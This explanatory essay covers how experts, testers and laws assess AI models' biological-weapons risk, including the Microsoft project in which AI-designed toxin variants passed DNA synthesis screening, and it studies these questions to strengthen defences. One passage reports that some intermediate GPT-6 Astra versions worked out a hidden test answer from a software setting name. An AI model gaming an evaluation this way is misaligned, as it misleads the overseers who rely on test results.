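Specialists can often spot errors in a plan by reading it. When Anthropic asked biodefence experts to assess its models in early 2025, some reported that the models' knowledge of parts of the subject had improved. Others thought the plans contained too many critical failures to work from beginning to end. These opinions are compatible, because one mistake can ruin an otherwise well-informed plan.

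Ackerman and colleagues asked 15 experts to grade 942 answers from an openly available model separately for accuracy, completeness and the danger they would pose if made public. Discarding the answers in which the model had mistaken the name of a bacterium for Brussels sprouts took no expertise. The remaining answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy, but only 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. About 88% of them reached the lower of two levels of concern for accuracy, but only 10% reached that level on all three measures, and 1% reached the higher level on all three.

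An automated test that counted correct answers would have made this model look far more dangerous than the experts thought it was. Such a test could also understate the danger, because it would fail an answer with a minor mistake even if a capable reader could easily correct it. The experts also estimated that a typical user would accept the model's answers about 81% of the time. That figure is a guess about other people's behaviour, which microbiologists have no special training in predicting.

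### Writing the tests

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test that the company wrote with specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some of the questions cover things that outsiders could learn only by tracking down the right researchers, and others cover problems whose answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. Someone without that background could not write these questions or notice an error in the answer key. OpenAI has not published the test, so models should not have seen the answers in training.

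The specialists also supplied the human scores for comparison. The experts' consensus was right 80% of the time, while the 80th-percentile score among individual experts with doctorates was 63%. In August 2025 every model OpenAI tested scored above 63% and none scored above 80%. The models therefore beat most individual experts but did not beat the consensus, so whether AI appears to outperform experts depends on which comparison is used.

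Biologists can also help decide what a safe test leaves out. Many test writers replace dangerous agents with harmless relatives, which reduces the information hazard. Ackerman and colleagues object that the public literature on a harmless relative can differ greatly from that on the real agent, so a model's score on the stand-in may overstate or understate its knowledge of the real agent. They included real agents but supplied no answer key, so anyone who obtained the questions would not also get the answers. As a result, experts have to grade every response by hand.

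### Drawing the line for a classifier

A classifier has to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology, and the words in a request are often a poor guide. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the organism that causes the disease, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom.

Biologists can describe the boundary between harmful and harmless uses more precisely. When Anthropic narrowed the classifier for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Its engineers then produced training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. The two groups depend on each other, because well-judged rules are of little use if users can easily get round the classifier, and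 making the classifier robust doesn't stop badly judged rules from blocking the wrong people.

OpenAI decides what its models may answer partly by level of detail. For dual-use requests from the general public, it trains them to give explanations that help an expert understand the subject but to withhold the practical detail a novice would need. Deciding how much detail is too much is again a judgement about the bottleneck, because it depends on what a novice would be unable to work out alone.

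### Reading flagged activity in context

After a system flags an account, an engineer can find out where the connection came from and which other accounts belong to the same person. This information is less useful for biology than for cybercrime, because evading a regional block is weak evidence that a scientist intends harm, and requests to analyse genetic data look much the same whether their purpose is legitimate or harmful.

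In the bird flu case from September 2026, Anthropic inferred from the labels and descriptions of the researcher's data that the group probably had physical access to the virus, which made the work more serious than a plan on paper. Only someone familiar with such data would be likely to notice this. Anthropic also had to read the exchanges closely to judge that Claude's help was mainly clerical, and access logs could not have established either point.

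### The argument from tacit knowledge

Biologists' judgement would matter less if people could learn laboratory work from documents. The best-known arguments that they cannot are in Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which both draw on interviews with former weapons scientists. Vogel criticised analysts for equating the spread of materials and published methods with the spread of ability. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several state programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's and concluded that experienced people and good organisation mattered more than access to information.

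They argue that a written method never contains everything its writer knows. Other people learn the rest by working beside someone who has the skill, and a team keeps that knowledge only while its members stay and talk to one another. Secrecy makes it harder to gain and keep such knowledge, because a covert group cannot freely recruit, consult outsiders or let its members share what they know. Such a group will therefore tend to achieve less than its documents would suggest. In one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples, a Soviet plant needed years of work, and help from experienced staff from elsewhere, to reproduce something other Soviet scientists had already developed and documented.

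AI could weaken this barrier because a model, unlike a document, can answer follow-up questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* cites Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work and argues that models may be lowering one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. It leaves open whether the finding extends to the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge.

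Anthropic uses the term "tacit knowledge" for two different things. One is skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction has reached the right point. The other is advice that experienced people pass on but seldom write down. A model can give this advice if enough of it is in the training data. OpenAI's test with Gryphon Scientific also mostly measures the second kind, because knowledge that fits into a multiple-choice answer can be written down. Models have since become much better at tests like this, so a lack of such advice is probably less of a barrier than it was.

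The evidence on manual skill is more mixed. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people and saw no benefit from its model. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many experts believed. Anthropic's procedures were fairly basic, though, and very few of the 153 novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished its harder sequence.

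Details of the larger trial support both sides. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 60% of them uploaded images for the model to analyse, so models may already help with some of what a novice has to see. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. During the trial, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Manual skill was still a serious obstacle for novices in mid-2025, even with the best models of the time.

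None of these studies tested the organisational half of the argument, because nobody in them had to keep a secret team together for years. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could therefore be right about why secret programmes fail even if they are wrong about how much a novice can learn from a machine.

### Microsoft and the DNA synthesis companies

The clearest example of biologists and security engineers working together comes from DNA synthesis companies, which make the DNA sequences that scientists order. The companies screen both the customer and the order before making the DNA. The screening software mostly looks for similarity to known sequences of concern, such as those linked to toxins.

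In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts how he and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, asked whether AI design tools could produce altered versions of a toxin that DNA suppliers' screening software would not recognise. Two major suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to check, and thousands of the altered versions passed their screening. Horvitz and Wittmann worked only on computers and made no toxin. Nobody established whether the altered versions would have been harmful, so the project revealed a weakness in the screening but did not measure the danger.

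The team had to decide whom to tell, so Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, who had long experience with zero-days, flaws that defenders do not yet know about. On their advice, the team adopted the routine of a computer emergency response team, which brings together the people who can repair a flaw and keeps the details confidential until they have done so. The group they assembled included specialists from synthesis companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity organisations.

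According to Wittmann, the major screening systems had a first repair within one or two weeks. The team then widened the test to 72 proteins to make sure the repair worked for more than the first toxin. The updated software flagged more of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work. In about July 2024, the team told synthesis companies worldwide about the weakness and the repair through their industry association. The association's members had heard nothing until a solution was available. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reported the results in Science.

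Repairing the software was much quicker than deciding what to publish. Wittmann recalls that the team wrote its first paper within a month, then spent eighteen months to two years working out how to release the information responsibly. Some advisers said that nobody should share such results because misuse could be catastrophic, while others said that nobody could build defences without them. The journal's reviewers asked for details that the team had held back.

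The team decided what to publish by asking how much each piece of data would help someone who already had access to the public tools. It published what seemed to add little risk and sorted the rest into three tiers. IBBIS helped design a process in which a committee reviews each request for the restricted material. Applicants need an affiliation with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. Rejected applicants receive the committee's reasons and can reply.

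This compromise has an advantage over keeping everything secret. Alexanian reports that scientists who had read earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity found this one much more convincing because it contained data. Tiered access could also let more outsiders check the threat models that developers now keep vague.

The security routine worked so well partly because the weakness was in software, which the companies could update. They could not have fixed a weakness in hospital capacity or vaccine production that way. The fix will also become outdated. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, wants the exercise repeated every six months, because the design tools in the study were already two years old when the paper appeared.

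### What biologists cannot judge

The contradictory advice in the Microsoft project is typical. The three chemists who assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 also disagreed widely about its usefulness. Biologists disagree partly because they specialise narrowly. A plant pathologist and a virologist may know little more about each other's subject than a good student does, and a panel of ten can leave out whole fields. A company that reports "expert biologists found no serious risk" should state the biologists' specialties.

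Many biologists also know nothing about terrorism or state weapons programmes. They can judge whether a procedure would work, but not whether a group would choose it, stay together long enough to finish it or avoid the police. Ackerman and colleagues argue that important parts of a biological threat are not strictly biological, and their 15 graders included specialists in covert operations by terrorists and states. Social scientists such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can explain why organisations with money and trained staff still fail. Intelligence analysts may know what real groups want and who funds them. Anthropic accepts that governments understand these groups' plans and intentions better than it does.

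Disagreements are harder to handle on a wider panel. Ackerman and colleagues discarded any score that was more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. Suppose three experts rate the danger of an answer at 2, 3 and 9 out of 10. The rule removes the 9, and the median falls from 3 to 2.5. In their pilot, the rule changed the medians by less than 2%. But in this example, the 9 might have come from the only person on the panel who had investigated a real plot. Ackerman and colleagues mention an alternative, the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's reasoning and then revise their scores. It takes more time and money, but it would give the other two experts a chance to learn why the third was worried.

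## Who should employ the experts, and who checks their conclusions?

Experts assessing the same model often disagree about how dangerous it is, so it matters who picks them, what they are allowed to see and whether anyone else can question their conclusions. AI companies employ some biologists and consult others. Staff can follow a model from early training into daily use. Outsiders usually get only a short time with a nearly finished model, but they have less to gain from its launch.

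### The case for biologists on staff

OpenAI runs some of its biological tests while a model is still in training, so its staff can notice a sudden improvement well before launch. Outside testers start much later. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. That is long enough to run existing tests, but probably too short to build a new one if the results are surprising.

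Some models are never released, so outside testing tied to a release would miss them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers one that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company will use only internally.

Staff can also see how a test goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a protein test that was meant to conceal how many of five candidates were correct. OpenAI analysed the transcripts and found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out the number from the name of a setting in the test software. Someone with only the scores could not have discovered this. OpenAI has since retired the test.

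Only the company can see what users do with a model after release. Anthropic's judgements about its five cases from September 2026 depended on private conversations, which it could not show to an outside panel without exposing the scientists. A biologist on staff can read such a conversation the day a classifier flags it, and can help the engineers correct the rules if the classifier was wrong.

### What an in-house team can miss

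A company's biologists know that a finding of serious risk could delay a launch their colleagues have worked on for months. This can affect a close decision even if nobody openly pressures them. People who work together every day also tend to settle on the same picture of the attacker. If that picture leaves out a type of attacker, their tests, classifier rules and final assessment may all miss it.

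Hiring more experts doesn't fully solve this, because there are so few of them. If there were 300 of the world-leading specialists whom CB-2 describes, and five AI companies each hired 20, a third of the field would work for a company with an interest in the answer. Governments and independent reviewers would have to recruit from the rest.

Company biologists also lack most of what intelligence agencies know about state programmes. A former official on staff may remember some of it but cannot legally write it into a company document. Companies therefore have to rely largely on public sources when planning for their most capable adversaries.

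Finding a gap in classifier coverage, such as the one The Next Web reported at Anthropic, takes an auditor who can inspect the company's systems. In-house biologists and outside testers are not well placed to catch ordinary operating failures like this. Outside testers who measure a model's abilities usually ask the company to switch the classifiers off, so their results cannot show whether the classifiers cover everyone they should.

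### What the companies disclose about their experts

OpenAI says outside experts on biosecurity, biological weapons and bioterrorism helped shape its threat model, tests and usage policies. People with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check its test data.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced three new tests of abilities that might help an expert create a novel threat. It based the provisional thresholds partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts. In one test, the model predicts how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. The threshold was 0.60, and OpenAI reported a score of 0.40. The company acknowledges that such thresholds are difficult to set. Alongside the thresholds, it gives the number of experts surveyed, but not their fields or how much they disagreed. The result would be much less reassuring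 if several of the 14 had proposed a threshold of 0.40.

At Anthropic, internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft each risk report, then collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify how many of these experts are biologists or what they specialise in. It does give staff some ways to object. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and anyone on staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

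According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. Mowshowitz calls this "rather bonkers crazy, especially if true". Musk's remark suggests that nobody at xAI has the job of objecting to a launch, though it doesn't show whether the company employs biologists.

Companies could disclose much more about their experts at little risk. They could say how many biologists assessed a model, what their specialties were, who paid them and whether any dissented. These details would be of no use to an attacker, but they would make it much easier for readers to judge a statement such as "our experts concluded that the risk is low".

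### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives an unusually full account of what an outside tester was allowed to do. SecureBio had access to several versions of the model with OpenAI's biological content filters off, including a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse requests. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

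GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and higher than any previously tested model on three. One of those tests covers facts that only a handful of specialists in the world know. The model scored 68% on it, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. The helpful-only version also got the highest score yet on a test of whether models can defeat DNA order screening, though SecureBio judged that its approach would be inconvenient for an attacker. The version intended for release refused that task.

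SecureBio's own virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians then tested the helpful-only version. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. Anthropic's testers reported similar weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5.1. The agreement is somewhat more convincing because the two groups worked for different employers and tested different companies' models.

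The least flattering result came from the test of safeguards, in which GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of the prompts that SecureBio classed as high-risk, while the best models refuse more than 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts correctly. SecureBio ran this test after the limited release, so the result could influence a wider launch but not the decision to give the first organisations access. A company would have little reason to advertise such a result, which is a good argument for letting testers publish under their own name.

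SecureBio has its own ties to the industry. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that it licenses its tests to several leading AI companies and receives industry grants. It has also supplied data and lists of dangerous topics used to design several models. SecureBio therefore sometimes tests models whose safeguards it helped to build. It has other income, including a multi-year philanthropic grant, so it could probably survive losing any one company as a customer.

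A subtler problem is that many organisations use the same tests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's work in documents about their models. If SecureBio's biologists have overlooked something, all five companies may overlook it too, and their matching results would look like independent confirmation.

### Government testers and national laboratories

Governments can fill some of the gaps left by companies and nonprofits. They can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of real weapons programmes, and they don't earn money from its release. The main government bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI says it works closely with both. The company also worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has the facilities and safety staff for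 laboratory trials that a software company would struggle to run.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that CAISI also test specialised biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. The testing would draw on TRAINS, a taskforce of several US agencies that tests AI for national security risks. But CSIS warned that the Trump administration had proposed cutting the budgets of CAISI and NIST, even though its AI plan relied on them.

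Government testers can run short of time as well as money. When the UK institute examined whether monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, a question separate from biology, it did not have time to complete the tests on longer tasks involving software tools. A biological assessment with the same time limit would have to leave out a great deal.

Government tests are not fully separate from the private ones either. Mueller and Donoughe mention a biology research contract with CAISI and a share in a contract to deliver biological tests to the EU's AI Office. Governments may have little choice if they want experienced testers, but a regulator, a company and an outside evaluator could then all be relying on the same few people.

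### Publishing enough to be checked

A detailed threat model is an information hazard, so developers publish versions that outsiders cannot fully check. They redact passages, show the full text only to selected readers, or publish just a summary of their conclusions.

Anthropic may redact a risk report for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, to protect privacy or to keep dangerous information from the public, so readers cannot assume that a redaction was made for safety. Anthropic has promised to disclose every redaction and to aim to give a short reason, but expects many of the reasons to be very general.

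Showing the text to selected readers works better if the public knows what they saw. Andrew Weber, who told Volz that the September 2026 cases were chilling, had read the report in advance, so the reaction was well informed. It would help to know whether Weber also saw the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

Summaries can mislead even when every number in them is right. In one SecureBio test, a model rebuilds published biological software from a scientific paper. The report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives its score as 82% of the original software's performance. OpenAI's later document gives the same model 69%, on six tasks that GPT-6 Astra also attempted, and gives Astra 83%. Astra's score seems to show almost no progress over the first figure for GPT-5.6 Sol but a large jump over the second. The two figures probably cover different sets of tasks, but a reader with only one of the documents would not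 know that there was another figure.

Companies can sometimes publish enough for outsiders to redo a calculation without revealing anything dangerous. For example, OpenAI's unpublished test with Gryphon Scientific has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, which is below the threshold, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting refusals as correct, as OpenAI does to be cautious, raises the score to 90%. Those two figures imply about 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so leaving the refusals out, as SecureBio does on its own tests, would give 86%. Outsiders can therefore work out, without seeing the questions, that Astra exceeds the threshold on two of the three scoring methods.

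### What METR found with private access

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section covered the danger that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

Anthropic based that conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. It had already disclosed that five people at first gave less reassuring answers and that it then contacted them. METR learned through private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that the other 15 people thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold.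 The later version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assumes that Anthropic would correct its statement about the survey.

Access to the questionnaire revealed a more serious weakness. Its most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%, so even sixteen identical answers could not establish that the risk was very low. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the expected answer, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of those conversations.

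METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, largely because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. But it judged the evidence in the report itself inadequate. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed the most useful finding, that Anthropic had reached a probably correct answer by a method that could easily fail with a stronger model.

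The arrangement had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic allowed publication without redactions, but if it had blocked the review, outsiders might not have learned the details. The process also took about nine weeks from the first private documents to publication. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

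### Has anyone reviewed a biological section this way?

METR did not review the same report's two chapters on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks the expertise. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a review of any company's biological risk chapter based on comparable private access. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision could only estimate how many experts had taken part, which suggests that they worked from public documents.

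Anthropic's rules don't require an outside review for biological risk alone, even if a model crosses CB-2. A review is compulsory only if a risk report has significant redactions and also covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic has decided that Mythos 5.2 does not cross that threshold, though Mowshowitz disputes this. The company's judgement about AI research therefore determines whether outsiders must see its full reasoning about biology.

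Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. That would be sensible, because the biological conclusions depend on the opinions of a small number of people, a kind of evidence METR found inadequate. A reviewer could check how Anthropic worded the rating scale and whether it had questioned experts again after an alarming answer. Anthropic concludes "with some uncertainty" that Claude Fable 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Its summary of that assessment cites outside testing by METR to support its findings on AI research, but no outside testing for biology.

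Anthropic wants reviewers who understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, have no financial interest in the company and do not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. For biology, they would also need to know the subject and ideally have access to classified information. Few organisations meet all of these conditions, but Anthropic's policy allows different reviewers to take different sections. A biosecurity group could assess the science while METR or a similar body examined the methods. The policy would also let reviewers publish anything that was not confidential, which is more freedom than METR had.

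### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. European and Californian law now require the largest developers to put their risk assessments in writing, but neither makes them submit a biological threat model to independent biologists.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply. The main duties of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

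| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers write down | A safety framework and a report on each model, which must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | A framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons |
| Who sees it | The EU's AI Office gets the full documents; the public gets summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks | The public gets the framework and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model, with redactions |
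| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None required, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |

The EU code comes closer to requiring an independent check. It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. So few evaluators are qualified in biology that companies might use the second exception often. An evaluator who tests the model also might not review the threat model that determined what to test. The AI Office receives the full report and so can review the threat model, but it would need biologists on staff or on contract.

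SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, among other reasons, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Investigators could later find out what a company knew. The law also bars retaliation against employees who assess catastrophic risks and warn the authorities of a serious danger. This could matter a great deal to a biologist whose employer has overruled a warning. Biologists who work as outside contractors may not have the same protection.

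Companies keep some of this legal work separate from their own policies. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other documents deal with SB 53's definition, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers biological threats, according to its page on voluntary commitments. Anyone who wants to know what the company has promised about biology therefore has to read both the policy and the other documents.

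New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. As signed, it takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee developers. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legislation that would go further by giving a government agency power to act on catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. The proposal is not law, but an agency with that power could demand the unredacted threat model and have its own experts examine it.

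## Why do threat models miss strategies nobody has thought of?

An agency that obtained a company's unredacted threat model could check every assumption in it. Finding what the company had missed would be much harder, because the agency's own experts might miss it too.

A threat model can fall short in three ways. Analysts may know about a route to harm but be unsure how likely it is. They may know about it and wrongly dismiss it. Or nobody on the defending side may have thought of it. More testing reduces uncertainty and can expose a wrong dismissal, but it does little to reveal a route that nobody has thought of.

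### Uncertain, dismissed and unconceived

Researchers know that a language model might help a novice in the laboratory, but not how much. The trial with 153 novices put the effect at 0.74 to 2.62 times the normal chance of success. A larger trial would narrow that uncertainty in a predictable way. With four times as many participants and the same central estimate, the range would have been about 1.0 to 1.9.

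Sometimes researchers know what they want to measure but have no good method. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists three potentially serious capabilities that were not assessed for this reason, including biological research that a model carries out by itself.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 to illustrate how analysts could dismiss a known method of attack. If experts had estimated beforehand how likely al-Qaeda was to choose the World Trade Center as its target and airliners as its weapon, each probability would have been small, and multiplying them by the expected deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But the terrorists chose their target and weapon to suit their aims rather than at random.

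Threat models can miss strategies partly because each one looks too unlikely when judged alone. If a plan involves five choices with ten equally likely options each, any particular plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being chosen. But an attacker who goes ahead will carry out one of the 100,000 possible plans, so an analyst who discards each plan as too unlikely will also discard the one the attacker uses.

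Convenience can also lead analysts to neglect a route. Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, argued in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that the field had concentrated on the wrong actors. He expects AI to help people with intermediate skills most, but most test subjects are novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful. Anthropic similarly designed its classifier with novices in mind, and it let specialists' toxin projects through as a result. Testing can correct such errors if somebody will pay to test a case that colleagues consider unlikely.

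Nobody can name a route that no one has thought of yet, so the only examples are dangers that people recognised late. Moulange gives the example of mirror life, a hypothetical form of life that researchers barely discussed ten years ago, and now counts it among the gravest biological dangers.

Tests cannot find a route that nobody has thought of, because they contain no questions about it. If a model fails 300 questions about ten listed routes, another 3,000 would strengthen the evidence about those ten, but the developer would still know nothing about an eleventh.

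Jackson and colleagues point out that the standard methods of risk assessment were developed in industries such as nuclear power and assume that analysts can identify failures in advance. Nuclear engineers know a reactor's components and can specify most of the ways it might fail. The assumption fits poorly with general-purpose AI, which people use for purposes its developers did not plan.

Most AI developers have not promised to look for threats outside the categories they already list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks kept to set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.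 The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than it promises. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

### The critique of the US bioterrorism assessment

American risk analysts argued over how to model a thinking opponent long before the debate about AI. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a set of computer models that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The department used an event tree, a diagram of the steps from the decision to attack to the consequences, with a probability for each branch. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' choices.

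DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In its 2008 report, the Council's committee objected that DHS had modelled terrorists' decisions as random events. That approach is appropriate for natural disasters, which don't respond to defences, but a terrorist is an intelligent adversary, an opponent who observes the defences and changes plan in response.

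The committee therefore argued that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It wanted analysts to describe what the adversary wants, knows and can do, and then work out which choice would best serve those aims given the defences, rather than ask experts how likely each choice is. The committee noted that DHS had based its probabilities on past events, whereas terrorists look ahead for weaknesses. It unanimously recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

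Many security agencies estimated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage it would do (consequence), much as Anterola and colleagues do for AI misuse. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such formulas can mislead because they ignore correlations between the terms.

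For example, suppose a defence works on nine days out of ten. Average vulnerability is 10%, so the formula predicts one success in ten attempts. But an attacker who can tell when the defence is down will wait for that day and succeed every time. The prediction is then too low by a factor of ten, even though the average is correct, because the attacks coincide with the weakness. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk similarly assume, without good reason, that their parameters are independent.

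Cox recommended a two-level model. The defenders predict the attacker's best response to each defence they could choose, then pick the defence for which that response does the least damage. One of the committee's proposals added a third level, in which the defenders respond to the attack using whatever their earlier investments provided.

### What happens when the attacker reacts

An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter. An attacker can attempt option A, with an expected harm of 10 units, or option B, with an expected harm of 6. Experts estimate an 80% chance that the attacker will choose A and a 20% chance of B. The defenders can either spend their whole budget on A, which cuts its expected harm by 90%, or split the budget between A and B, which halves the expected harm of each.

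| Defence | Expected harm if the 80% and 20% stay fixed | Expected harm if the attacker sees the defence and picks the more harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 10 |
| Everything on A | 2.0 | 6 |
| Divided between A and B | 4.6 | 5 |

Spending everything on A is worse than dividing the money if the attacker can react, because the attacker will switch to B. With fixed probabilities, it looks more than twice as good. The experts may have been right about the attacker's original preference, but their estimate went out of date when the defenders acted on it.

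Keeping the defences secret would not fully solve the problem, because the attacker may also know things that the defenders don't. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A defender who relies on these figures expects the attacker to choose B and protects only against B.

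But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will and the attacker uses B, and a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker tries A instead. On Brown and Cox's assumptions about casualties, protecting only against B would save an average of 540,000 lives, while dividing the protection would save 576,000. This modest advantage disappears if the research is too weak to change the attacker's choice. An AI model that helped an attacker compare options could therefore make a defender's estimates less reliable even if it didn't help carry out the attack.

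Publishing a ranking of likely attacks can make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defenders' list of five possible attacks and avoids the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacks ranked as most likely then have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might instead choose whichever attack the defenders ranked as most likely to succeed, and a ranking made by drawing lots would then predict the attack just as well.

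All these models are still limited to a list of options. They can stop analysts from dismissing option B because the attacker used to prefer option A, but they cannot add an option C that nobody has written down. The committee also recommended a strategy for rapidly assessing "newly recognized" threats, but the assessment can't begin until somebody has recognised the threat.

### The case for fixed estimates

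In its review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) replied that the proposed alternatives would turn into planning for the worst case, because they assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most harm. DHS said that even the US government, with its sophisticated models, cannot always predict this. It argued that a realistic model would need to include what the terrorists believe, and that nobody has good data on those beliefs. It also said that intelligence analysts had already considered the adversary's aims when they gave their probabilities.

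The department's best evidence was a simpler decision analysis, run alongside the main model, that confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This suggests that much of the ranking did not depend on the disputed method. But the department produced both analyses, so they may share mistakes, and comparing them could not reveal a threat missing from both.

The debate continued in academic journals. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the older approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), calling expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and Ezell had co-written the expert note that accompanied the department's reply. Brown had served on the committee that criticised the assessment.

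*The Path Forward*, a chapter from the National Academies' later review of risk analysis at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), keeps threat, vulnerability and consequence as the components of risk but does not require multiplying them. It recommends that DHS recognize how complex each component is in the case of terrorism and build up its expertise in social science, which could help analysts understand how adversaries make decisions.

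This compromise seems right because attackers differ in how much they react. Fixed estimates may work well for a novice who gives up after one refusal, but they are much less suitable for a state programme that can study the safeguards and switch suppliers. Even in the invented example, the fixed estimates correctly showed that either defence was better than none.

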